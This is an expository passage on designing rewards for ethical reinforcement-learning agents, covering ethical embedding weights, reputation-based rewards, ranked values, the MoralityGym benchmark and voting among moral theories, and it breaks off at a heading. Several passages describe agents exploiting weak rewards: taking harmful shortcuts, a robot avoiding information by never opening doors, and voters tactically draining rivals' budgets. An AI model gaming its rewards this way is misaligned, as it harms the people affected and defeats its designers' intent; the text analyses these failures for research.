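Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues summarise the assumption that an ethical policy exists as "ought implies can", but being able to obey the norm is not enough. Suppose the care-home robot has promised to visit Ann, and breaking the promise carries a penalty of 1. In the same hour it could instead comfort two distressed residents, which earns a reward of 1 for each. Keeping the promise gives an ethical value of 0, and breaking it gives $-1 + 2 = 1$. No single policy both avoids the penalty and earns the full reward, so no ethical policy exists. If the designer chose a large weight anyway, the robot would break its promise.

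According to the 2021 paper, having two ethical reward functions prevents the agent from accumulating praiseworthy acts while neglecting its duties. But both functions get the same weight, so the protection comes from assuming that the policy with the highest total ethical reward is also the best on each function. The designer has to check that this assumption holds.

### Finding the smallest weight

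Checking every policy would be hopeless even in a modest environment, since 20 states with four actions each allow about a trillion deterministic policies. The algorithm relies on the convex hull, which is the set of policies that come first under some choice of weights. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the part of the convex hull in which the task has weight 1 and the ethical weight is positive.
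2. Find the value vector with the highest ethical value and the one with the second highest.
3. Solve for the weight at which the first overtakes the second, and choose any weight above it.

Two vectors are enough because each policy's blended value, plotted against $w_e$, is a straight line that starts at its task value and has its ethical value as its slope. The convex hull contains the lines that are highest at some weight. As the weight grows, steeper lines overtake shallower ones, so the last change is always between the two steepest lines in the hull.

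For the first step, the algorithm adapts convex hull value iteration, which keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single best value and discards those that are not optimal under any weights. If the hull contains $n$ policies, this takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as solving the problem for one reward. The standard form also requires the environment's transition probabilities.

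### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a small grid. Two agents walk side by side to their destinations, and a piece of rubbish blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can move forward, left or right, or push the rubbish in any of those directions. The right agent has a 50% chance of standing still on the first step and otherwise walks forward. Pushing the rubbish aside is the fastest way through, but the rubbish may hit the right agent.

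The left agent receives 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Its ethical reward is −10 for hitting the neighbour and +10 for putting the rubbish in a bin. The discount factor is 0.7. Three policies make up the relevant part of the convex hull, with these values in the workshop version:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
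| Unethical: push the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented: never hit the neighbour | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Ethical: always use the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The task values show what civility costs. With these rewards, 4.67 corresponds to arriving on the fourth step and 0.59 to arriving on the sixth, so using the bin takes two extra steps. The regimented policy's values are what one would expect if it used the bin half the time. (The 2021 conference paper gives different values for the first two policies but arrives at the same final threshold.) The last change happens where

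$$1.43 + 1.2\,w_e = 0.59 + 2.4\,w_e,$$

which gives $w_e = 0.7$. The researchers set the weight to 0.71 and trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single reward. Its values settled at 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 episodes, so it had learned to use the bin.

The 2022 paper uses the same game with ethical rewards of −1 and +1, and the required weight rises to 7. The weight has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. If somebody combined the new rewards with the old weight of 0.71, pushing the rubbish aside regardless would score about 4.3 and using the bin about 0.8. (The paper's own account of the training run still gives a weight of 0.71 and an ethical value of 2.4, so it presumably describes the older rewards.)

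### Rare harms and narrow margins

Suppose a shortcut is worth 9 more than the permitted route but always involves a violation with a penalty of 1. The permitted route is better if $9 - w_e < 0$, so the weight must be above 9. If the violation happens with a probability of only 0.01, the permitted route is better if $9 - 0.01\,w_e < 0$, so the weight must be above 900. With a weight of 500, the agent would avoid the shortcut if the violation were certain but take it if the probability were 0.01.

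The designer also has to know the probability of a violation. If the true risk is 1%, there is about a 37% chance that 100 test runs contain no violation, and the designer might conclude that no penalty is needed. The designer could instead write a norm against taking the shortcut, rather than penalising the harm when it occurs. Taking the shortcut then always counts as a violation, so the weight only has to exceed 9. But the designer must decide which risks to forbid, which is the problem Huemer raised for absolute prohibitions.

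Even a correct weight may be hard for the agent to learn from. With a weight of 901, the shortcut is worse than the permitted route by only 0.01 on average, while the penalty on a single trip is either 0 or 901, with a standard deviation of about 90. The agent would need about 80 million trips to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.01. With a weight of 1,800, the average difference is 9, and about 400 trips would be enough to reduce the standard error to that size.

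Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight because they want to interfere as little as possible with the agent's original environment, but this leaves a narrow margin between policies. At a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy in the civility game scores 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282, so an agent that achieves 99.5% of the best possible score may be using the bin only half the time.

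Dargasz, who uses ethical embedding in part of his own work, notes that the guarantee applies once the agent has learned a good enough approximation of the optimal policy. The proof also shows how good it has to be. Let $w^{*}$ be the smallest sufficient weight. If a policy's blended value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, its ethical value is within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{w_e - w^{*}}$$

of the best. With a weight of 0.71, a small loss of blended value can hide an ethical loss 100 times as large. With a weight of 1.7, the ethical loss can be no larger than the blended one. A designer whose agent learns imperfectly should therefore set the weight well above the minimum.

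### Large and continuous environments

The proof breaks down if the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose a robot can cut a corner by any amount $x$ between 0 and 1. Doing so saves time worth $\sqrt{x}$ and causes $x$ units of discomfort to people nearby. The robot maximises $\sqrt{x} - w_e x$, and its best choice is

$$x = \frac{1}{4w_e^2}$$

for any weight of at least one half. It cuts the corner by 0.25 when the weight is 1 and by 0.0025 when the weight is 10, but no finite weight brings the amount to zero. Very small violations gain a lot of time for each unit of harm, so the ratios in the proof have no maximum. The designer could solve this by charging a full point for any violation, however small. A weight above 1 would then be enough, because cutting the corner never saves more than 1.

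The theorem still applies to large finite environments, but computing the convex hull may be impractical, in which case the designer has to guess a weight and test it. In the Craftax experiments of Singh and colleagues, killing a harmless creature earned about 2.5 points and incurred a penalty of 10 points multiplied by the ethical weight. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty was only 1 point, less than the gain, and the agent killed in 76% of episodes. With a fixed penalty of 10, four times the typical gain, agents still killed in about 1% of episodes after a billion steps of training. A rough estimate of the gain from a violation was therefore a useful guide, but it didn't eliminate violations.

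### What the separate objectives were for

Ethical embedding produces a single reward, a weighted sum of several objectives. The method uses the separate objectives to find the weights, though someone who doubts that morality fits into a single number might expect the objectives to replace the sum. The theorem shows that fixed weights producing ethically optimal behaviour always exist in a finite environment that allows an ethical policy.

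An ethical weight computed for one environment may not work in another. Suppose the bin in the civility game were further away, so that using it delayed both the disposal and the agent's arrival by two more steps. The ethical policy's task value would fall to −1.41 and its ethical value to 1.18. An agent that left the rubbish but avoided the neighbour could still arrive on the fifth step, for a task value of 2.27. The ethical weight would now have to exceed 3.1, and an agent with the old weight of 0.71 would stop using the bin. The designer would have to run the algorithm again, even though the meaning of civility hasn't changed. The designer also needs separate records of $R_N$ and $R_E$ to see which requirement an agent broke.

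In finding the weight, the algorithm also finds the value of the ethically optimal policy and, with a little bookkeeping, the policy itself. A designer who controls the agent could therefore have it follow that policy without the embedding. The embedding is more useful when the designer controls the rewards but someone else supplies the learning algorithm, which fits Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' description of their work as designing environments.

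The 2022 paper claims an advantage over constrained Markov decision processes, which it says cannot express an ordering between objectives. That claim seems too strong, because a designer could first compute the highest achievable ethical value and then maximise task value subject to reaching it. This gives the same policies, and the smallest ethical weight is the penalty at which the constraint starts to hold.

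### Reputation instead of a fixed weight

*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the agent's task reward by a reputation between 0 and 1 instead of using a separate ethical reward. It divides norms into two groups. Safety and legal norms are written as rules, and the system replaces any action that breaks them with the closest permitted one. Social norms come from data, and the agent may violate them, but doing so lowers its reputation.

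At each step, the system scores the agent's compliance as a number $\delta_t$ from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it followed all the norms. It then updates the reputation $q$:

$$q_{t+1} = \min\{\,q_t + \alpha(e^{q_t} - 1) + 0.001,\ \delta_t\,\}.$$

A violation lowers the agent's reputation at once, and good behaviour restores it slowly at first and then faster. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how fast it recovers. A reputation of 0 takes four steps to recover fully with $\alpha = 10$ and 45 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$. A positive task reward $r$ becomes $q_{t+1}r$, and a negative one becomes $(2 - q_{t+1})r$, so an agent with a low reputation gains less and loses more. The agent observes its reputation as part of the state.

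A grid with 49 squares shows the effect. The goal is worth 100, every other step costs 1, and social norms forbid walking on the lawn. Varys and colleagues compare three routes:

| Steps needed to recover | Worst offender | Lesser offender | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The route around the lawn becomes the best once recovery takes nine steps. Its value doesn't depend on the recovery time, because an agent that follows the norms keeps a reputation of 1. The designer can therefore lengthen the recovery time until the agent complies, much as one can raise an ethical weight without reducing the value of a policy that has no violations.

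Multiplying the reward has an advantage over adding a penalty. If every task reward became ten times as large, a fixed penalty might no longer deter the agent, but the reward lost through a bad reputation would also grow tenfold. However, this loss depends on timing. The worst offender earns 86 with a four-step recovery because it regains its reputation just before it reaches the goal. An agent that misbehaves long before its next large reward, or just after its last one, loses very little, however serious the violation.

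Varys and colleagues also tested HAVA in a traffic simulator, where a car had to cross a busy junction. The rules covered the speed limit and who had priority, and the social norms covered acceleration and braking. If the car deviated by more than 1 km/h from the learned range of speeds, its reputation fell to 0.

| Agent | Typical finishing time (steps) |
|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 |
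| HAVA, 45 steps to recover | 225 |
| HAVA, 4 or 15 steps to recover | about 200 |
| Written rules only | about 150 |
| Learned norms only | about 160 |

With written rules alone, the car accelerated aggressively to avoid waiting. With learned norms alone, it accelerated more like a human driver but then crossed without stopping and endangered other vehicles. HAVA with slow forgiveness deviated from the human speeds by 0.8 km/h on average, and the two sets of speeds did not differ significantly (p = 0.42).

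That result doesn't prove that the car drives like a person, since the test only failed to detect a difference. The human drivers were also simulated, using the same traffic model that enforced the safety rules. The experiment is better evidence for combining the two kinds of norms than for the reputation formula, because Varys and colleagues did not compare HAVA with an agent that had the same norms and an ordinary penalty. They found the recovery time by trial and error, and unlike ethical embedding, HAVA has no proof that a suitable setting exists.

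### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used hand-written moral rewards to train agents based on large language models. Developers usually align such models with data about which answers people prefer, which leaves the underlying values implicit. Tennant and colleagues wrote the values directly into a reward and trained the models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs for one round are:

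| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | agent 0, partner 4 |
| Agent defects | agent 4, partner 0 | 1 each |

A selfish agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does in that round. The utilitarian reward is the two players' total payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating always adds 2 to this total, so a utilitarian agent should cooperate even with a partner who exploits it. The deontological reward penalises the agent for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but not for defecting against one who has just defected.

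If the deontological penalty is the agent's only reward, its size doesn't affect which behaviour is best. If the agent also earns the game's points, the size matters, and the penalty needed depends on the partner. Defecting against a partner who always cooperates gains 1 point per round, so the penalty must be more than 1. Tennant and colleagues also trained agents against tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. Against it, cooperating earns more points in a long game if the discount factor is above one third, so no penalty is needed. They also trained two language models against each other. Each model's environment changes as its partner learns, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' single-agent theorem no longer applies.

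Tennant and colleagues report that moral training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with similar payoff tables. They present moral rewards as a promising general solution that might be cheaper and more transparent than current methods. The rewards are transparent, since anyone can read them and see what they penalise, but the claim that they are a general solution has less support. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to demonstrate generalisation, and that the method rewards only the final choice, which makes the model's reasons hard to interpret. A model that cooperates in a second game may have learned a moral rule or just how to pick the cooperative move in games of this kind.

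## Several values in a fixed order of priority

The ethical embeddings described so far give the agent one moral value, such as civility, alongside its task. Most jobs involve several values, which can conflict. One way to settle these conflicts is to rank the values once and apply the same ranking in every situation.

### The same options under different orders

Lexicographic priority ranks policies much as a dictionary sorts words, by their first letter and then by their second. Number the objectives from the most important down. Policy $\pi$ beats policy $\rho$ if, for some objective $i$,

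$$V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\rho} \quad \text{and} \quad V_j^{\pi} = V_j^{\rho} \ \text{ for every } j < i.$$

Suppose the care-home robot can do its night round in three ways, each scored out of 10 for the residents' safety, their privacy and the laundry delivered.

| Round | Safety | Privacy | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick visit to every room | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Slow, quiet visit to every room | 10 | 5 | 3 |
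| Listening at the doors | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the robot ranks safety first, privacy second and laundry third, it chooses the slow visit, because the two kinds of visit tie on safety and the slow one is better for privacy. If laundry comes second and privacy third, it chooses the quick visit. If privacy or laundry comes first, it listens at the doors.

With safety first, listening would lose even if it scored 9.99 on safety and the visits scored nothing on privacy or laundry. The order ignores the size of differences, so the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss in the lower-ranked values. Exact ties are also rare when the values are averages over chance events, so the lower-ranked values may hardly ever affect the choice.

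### Learning with a ranking

A lexicographic agent can learn a separate estimate, for each objective, of the reward that will follow from each action. In every state it then filters its options:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest estimate on the top objective.
2. Among those, it keeps the actions with the highest estimate on the next objective.
3. It continues down the ranking until one action is left or the objectives run out.

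The estimates for lower-priority objectives have to assume that the agent will apply the same filter to its later choices. Otherwise they would include laundry that the robot could deliver only by neglecting safety.

Estimates learned from experience almost never tie exactly, so random errors in the safety estimates would determine which action the agent chooses. In 2022, Joar Skalse and three co-authors published lexicographic versions of several deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The version that estimates action values keeps every action whose estimated value is within a small tolerance of the best. The versions that directly adjust a policy use Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable penalties that also enforce limits on violations. In these versions, the agent learns how well it can do on the top objective, then improves the next one while the penalty discourages any loss on the top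 one.

Slack can add up over an episode. If the agent gives up as much as $\tau$ of the top objective at every step, it can lose up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is $10\tau$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Slack can also make the agent's choices depend on options it doesn't take. Suppose three rounds score 10, 9.5 and 9 on safety and 3, 6 and 9 on privacy, and the slack is 0.5. The filter keeps the first two rounds, and the robot chooses the second because it scores higher on privacy. If the first round becomes unavailable, the filter keeps the other two, and the robot switches to the third. This violates Brown's dominance condition, so no fixed score for each round could reproduce the robot's choices.

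The usual fix is for the designer to set a threshold in advance. The agent replaces each value $V_i$ with $\min(V_i, C_i)$, where $C_i$ is the level that counts as enough, and then applies the lexicographic order. With a safety threshold of 9, all three rounds in the table tie on safety, and the robot listens at the doors. If no round reaches the threshold, safety has strict priority again.

A threshold doesn't depend on which other options are available, but it makes small differences around the cutoff decisive. A round that scores 8.9 on safety loses to one that scores 9, whatever their effects on privacy. Yet as long as safety stays at 9 or above, the robot would give up a whole point of it for one more bag of laundry. The designer has to decide how much safety is enough, because the ranking doesn't specify it.

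### Weights for a ranked set of values

Fixed weights can also give a lexicographically best policy the highest score. Suppose the priority order is safety, then privacy, then laundry, and laundry has a weight of 1. The slow visit beats the quick one if $3w_P > 4$, so the privacy weight $w_P$ must be above 1.33. It beats listening if the safety weight $w_S$ is above $4w_P + 6$. With weights of 12 for safety and 1.4 for privacy, the slow visit scores 130, the quick one 129.8 and listening 129.6. If the privacy weight is 1 instead, the quick visit wins, which is the correct result when laundry ranks second, above privacy.

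The proof for a single moral value extends to a ranking because, in a finite environment, each value has a smallest non-zero gap between deterministic policies. Starting from the bottom of the ranking, the designer can give each value a weight so large that its smallest gap outweighs the largest possible difference on everything below it. The weights become very large when the gaps are tiny. For example, if listening scored 9.99 on safety instead of 9, the safety weight would have to exceed 1,160.

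In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) develop the theory and algorithms for building an environment in which an agent is sure to learn behaviour aligned with several moral values while it pursues its task. Their algorithm combines multi-objective reinforcement learning with linear programming, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear conditions, such as those on $w_P$ and $w_S$ above. The agent's task counts as one of the values, called achievement. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, the values form a complete ranking in which achievement never comes first.

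The 2026 paper's example is an autonomous vehicle with the values safety, achievement and comfort. Because achievement cannot come first, four orders are possible. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the vehicle's ethical behaviour depended on the order. A vehicle that ranks achievement above comfort would presumably brake late whenever this saves time without reducing safety. With the opposite ranking, it would presumably accept a much longer journey for slightly gentler braking.

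They also used an artificial environment to measure how the computation needed for the guarantee grows with the number of values. This growth is hard to avoid, because a policy that scores poorly on one value may be the best available compromise among others. If 1,000 policies had independent random scores on each value, about 7 would be Pareto-efficient with two values, 29 with three and 157 with five. An algorithm that searches for weights can ignore the unsupported policies among these, but it still has more candidates to compare as values are added.

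### Ethical embedding with several agents

The weight that an agent needs can depend on what other agents do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extended ethical embedding to groups of agents, with one moral value ranked above each agent's own task.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues build their definitions on the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. In an ethical equilibrium, every agent earns as much ethical reward as it can, given what the others do. In a best-ethical equilibrium, each agent also achieves the highest task value it can while remaining ethical. All agents receive the same ethical reward for the same action, and the ethical weight is the same for everyone because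 the researchers consider it unfair to reward some agents more than others for behaving well.

The theorem requires more than the existence of a best-ethical equilibrium. Each agent must have a single policy that, *whatever the others do*, is ethically best and has the highest task value among the agent's ethical policies. If such policies exist in a finite environment, some finite weight makes following them the best choice for every agent under the blended reward.

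The condition fails in some ordinary situations. Suppose a fallen resident is too heavy for one robot to lift, and a robot that tries alone will cause an injury. Each robot should lift only if the other one does, so neither has a policy that is best in every case. The theorem covers duties that an agent can fulfil without relying on the others.

The test was a version of the gathering game, in which agents collect apples to survive. Some agents are much better at collecting than others, and a donation box lets them share. The moral value was beneficence. Each agent learned independently with Q-learning. With the computed weight, the agents learned when to donate and when to take apples, which compensated for their unequal abilities and ensured their survival.

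This exact method must find equilibria and use learning algorithms that are guaranteed to converge, which is impractical in large environments. In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues relaxed the goal to an equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. They also gave a practical reason to keep the weight low: very large rewards make deep reinforcement learning unstable.

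Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extended this approach in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained a reference policy with a multi-agent version of one of Skalse's lexicographic algorithms, putting the ethical reward first. They then used binary search to look for the lowest weight on the ethical reward at which agents with a blended reward behaved about as ethically as the reference. Binary search repeatedly tests the middle of an interval and keeps the half that must contain the answer.

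Their game had five agents and lasted 500 steps. Efficient agents had an 85% chance of picking up an apple, and inefficient ones had 15%. Each agent needed 40 apples to survive. An agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 for each donation and for each step on which it had too few apples. The ethical reward was 0.7 for donating surplus apples and −1 for taking from the box without needing to. Since the bonus was smaller than the penalty, an agent couldn't raise its ethical score by repeatedly taking an apple out and donating it again.

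| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight found | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All five survive, reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| All five survive, blended reward with that weight | 100% | 98% |
| All five survive, no ethical reward | 10% | 66% |

A donation loses the agent 1 and earns it 0.7, so by itself it yields a net gain only if the weight on the 0.7 is above 1.43. Both weights the search found were higher. A weight of 5 hardly improved ethical behaviour but reduced the agents' task rewards. For each game, the search took six training runs averaging about 70 million steps each, in addition to the run for the reference policy.

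The survival rates don't show that the inefficient agent did worse under the blended reward. In the game with four efficient agents, its task value was −7.9 under the reference policy and −18.1 under the blended reward, presumably because it spent longer without enough apples. The search didn't detect this because it compared only ethical rewards. It also summed those rewards over all five agents, so a surplus for one could offset a shortfall for another.

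### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing agents against different rankings. Its 98 scenarios are based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless somebody intervenes. The agent is a robot on a grid that has to reach a goal. On the way, it can pull levers to divert trolleys, and it can push people, animals and other robots.

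Each norm describes a pattern of behaviour, states whether the agent must or must not show it, and has a unique rank. A policy receives a score $M_i$ from 0 to 1 for how well it obeys norm $i$. The "morality metric" is the weighted average of these scores. The lowest norm, number $k$, has a weight of 1, and the others follow from

$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\right).$$

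Here $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant. An improvement of $\beta$ on one norm adds more to the weighted total than perfect scores on all lower-priority norms combined. For two norms and $\beta = 0.01$, the weights are 200 and 1.

In one scenario, a trolley is about to kill five people. The robot can divert it to a track where it will kill three, or push one bystander in front of it, killing only the bystander. The two norms are to avoid harming anyone by pushing them and to minimise deaths. The formula gives these scores:

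| Action | Deaths | Score if not pushing ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the order changes the best action from diverting the trolley to pushing the bystander. The table also shows that a failure can be hard to see in a single score. When the norm against pushing ranks first, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002, so a reader who sees 0.995 would think the robot had behaved almost perfectly. The benchmark avoids this problem by also reporting a separate score for each norm.

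Longer rankings make the weights very large. With five norms and $\beta = 0.01$, the top weight is about 206 million. The single-precision numbers common in deep learning are 16 units apart at that size, so adding 1 for the lowest norm wouldn't change the total.

Rosen and colleagues used four rankings. One minimises harm to humans, then animals, then robots. Another puts direct, personal harm above total harm for each of these groups. The remaining two add a norm against harm to the agent itself. The researchers trained four kinds of agent and compared them with one that acted at random. The averages below cover the 14 combinations of ranking and scenario type for which they report results.

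| Agent | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended reward (task reward minus weighted moral cost) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Constrained policy optimisation (limit on moral cost) | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Random actions | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Moving penalty (limit on moral cost) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Task reward only | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe reinforcement learning methods often fail on these dilemmas. The agent with a moving penalty did worse than random in 13 of the 14 combinations. The blended reward came first in all 14, contrary to the expectation that separate objectives perform better. However, the blended agent had an advantage because it trained on a moral cost that uses the same weights as the metric. The two constrained methods also add all the violations into one cost and limit the total, so they don't enforce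 each rank separately either. None of the agents was lexicographic, although Rosen and colleagues note that such methods lack benchmarks.

The random agent scored 0.96 in one combination where constrained policy optimisation scored 0.85. An agent that moves at random may obey a high-ranking ban on pushing people only because it rarely pushes anyone, so a high score isn't evidence of moral reasoning.

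Another weakness of the training cost is that it penalizes an agent only once per episode for breaking a norm about actions. After the agent has pushed one person, the ban on pushing adds no penalty for pushing a second, and only the lower-ranked norm about the number of people harmed can discourage that.

### Does one order fit every situation?

Knoks and Slavkovik welcome ranked values because separate rewards can represent different kinds of moral reason, but they object to using the same ranking in every situation. In their example, from the philosopher Peter Singer, you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Saving the child clearly matters more, but they argue that in other situations keeping a promise could matter more than welfare.

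Neither order of welfare and promises is acceptable for the care-home robot. If it ranks welfare first, it will rightly abandon its promised visit to Ann when another resident is drowning in the bath, but it will also abandon the visit to bring somebody a second cushion. If it ranks promises first, it will let the resident drown.

Fixed weights handle this example better than a fixed order does. If the penalty is 1,000 for a death, 5 for a broken promise and 1 for a missing cushion, the robot breaks its promise for the drowning resident but not for the cushion. The same weights work in both cases because the harms differ in size. Fixed weights would help less if the importance of the promise itself varied. A promise obtained by deception may not count at all, so the penalty for breaking it would have to depend on how the robot came to make it.

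Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that the promise still matters when the child's life outweighs it. It can explain why you feel you should apologise to your friend. A robot with a separate reward for promises has a record of the one it broke, even if its priorities were right, and could use that record to trigger an apology.

Their other objection is that achievement, meaning success at a task, isn't a moral value and belongs with the agent's self-interest. If achievement always ranked last, the agent would choose the most effective of the morally best policies. If it ranks higher, the agent sometimes gives up a moral value for its task, which Knoks and Slavkovik say trains it to behave immorally.

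Calling the task a moral value does hide this trade-off. But if a strict order always puts the task last, the care-home robot would never deliver laundry if staying away gave the residents slightly more privacy. A designer could reasonably put the task above minor comforts, or set a threshold for privacy, as long as the decision is explicit.

A conditional order would let the ranking change with the situation. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) gives the example of a reinforcement learning agent that controls the traffic lights at a road junction. Road users may care about safety, sustainability, travel time or waiting time, depending on the traffic. The care-home robot could similarly put welfare first when a life is in danger and promises first at other times, which would settle both the drowning and cushion cases.

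The designer would then have to write the conditions, which is as difficult as writing exceptions to norms. The conditions could also give the robot a reason to avoid information, as with the agent that Armstrong considered. If the robot ranks privacy first unless it *knows* that a resident is in danger, it can protect everyone's privacy by never opening a door. The designer could instead make the order depend on whether a resident is actually in danger, but the robot would then need a rule for a 1% chance that somebody has fallen, so the designer would again have to choose a threshold.

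Dividing the values more finely can avoid some of these problems. The robot could rank preventing serious harm first, keeping promises second and providing small comforts third. This fixed order gives the right answer for both the drowning resident and the cushion, so the existing methods for ranked values still apply. This ranking doesn't help with a promise obtained by deception unless the designer makes that a separate category too. Each new category adds to the work of finding the weights and raises the top weight.

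*Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, presents a method that does not use a fixed order of priority. It computes the Pareto-efficient protocols, which are policies that recommend actions for each situation, and lets an organisation's decision-makers choose one. The paper uses firefighters as an example. A protocol can favour one value in some situations and another elsewhere, without a general rule for when the priorities change. But the decision-makers have to compare the protocols themselves, and a protocol computed for one environment may not be efficient in another.

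## Voting among moral theories

If moral theories scored actions in the same units, an agent could multiply each theory's score for an action by the agent's credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. Philosophers call a theory's score for an action the action's choice-worthiness, and they call this rule maximising expected choice-worthiness. Without common units, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of how to scale each theory's scores. Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* has the theories vote instead. Philosophers had mostly considered one-off choices between whole outcomes, but a robot reaches an outcome through many small actions, so each vote has to take into account what the robot will do next.

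### Proportional say

Ecoffet and Lehman start from what they call proportional say, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. In their version, every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up that budget at the same rate for every theory. The agent then multiplies each theory's votes by that theory's credence.

Ecoffet and Lehman show that giving each theory a budget in proportion to its credence is not equivalent to multiplying its votes by its credence. They use a voting rule in which the number of votes is the square root of the budget spent. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, utilitarianism gets $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ votes and deontology gets $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, so utilitarianism wins. Now suppose a philosopher distinguishes two kinds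 of deontology, each with 20% credence, which agree about the case. Together they get $2\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.89$ votes, so deontology wins. Multiplying the votes by credence avoids this problem, because two shares of 20% count for as much as one share of 40%.

### Drawing lots

A random dictator is a simpler way to give each theory its share. The agent draws one theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence, and does whatever that theory ranks first. But this rules out compromise, as in the following case:

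| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Theory 2 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

A random dictator never chooses B, although B is almost as good as the best option according to both theories. With equal credences in the two theories, the random dictator's choice scores an average of 50 on each theory's scale, while B scores 99.

The other problem is what Ecoffet and Lehman call the "doomsday button". Suppose one of the agent's actions would permanently shut down the internet. Theories with a combined credence of 99.9% rate this as terrible, but a theory opposed to all technology, with a credence of 0.1%, ranks it first. If the agent draws a new dictator at every step, it has about a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps.

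Drawing once, before deployment, would reduce the risk from one robot. But other teams would deploy other robots, and every change in the credences would seem to require another draw. Proportional-chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, carries the same risk unless the voters can negotiate an agreement first.

### Arrow's conditions

A rule that doesn't rely on chance has a different difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow described three conditions that a voting rule should meet, which Ecoffet and Lehman adapt to moral theories:

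- **Non-dictatorship.** The outcome doesn't always follow the preferences of one theory chosen in advance.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If every theory ranks A above B, the agent doesn't choose B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the agent chooses A over B, adding another option doesn't make it choose B.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no deterministic rule can meet all three conditions for every combination of rankings. His theorem concerns rankings, but the theories here give scores. If those scores had common units, a credence-weighted sum would meet all three conditions. The impossibility returns when the theories' units can't be compared, which is exactly when the agent needs a vote, so designers have to decide which condition to give up.

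### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory has its own voting program. At every step, the program for theory $i$ casts a vote $V_i(s,a)$ for each available action, using negative numbers to vote against an action. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i C_i V_i(s,a),$$

where $C_i$ is the theory's credence. A vote costs its absolute size, so +2 and −2 cost the same. The budget has to last for the whole episode, and a voter that tries to overspend has its votes scaled down to what it can afford.

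Ecoffet and Lehman's conference talk works through one such vote on a trolley problem:

| | Do nothing | Switch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 20%) | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Theory 2 (credence 80%) | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Credence-weighted total | −0.2 | 0.4 | |

The agent switches. Theory 1 had 3.5 left in its budget and Theory 2 had 2.1, so their budgets at the start of the next step are 0.5 and 0.6.

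Each voter is a neural network that learns, in competition with the others, to maximise its own theory's total score over the episode. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium among the voters. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried a rule that deducts the square of each vote from the voter's budget. Economists generally prefer this rule, but it made training less stable.

The voters have a strong incentive to vote tactically. A voter might even steer the agent into situations where a rival theory has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its budget. Ecoffet and Lehman mention this possibility but do not test it.

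### Variance voting

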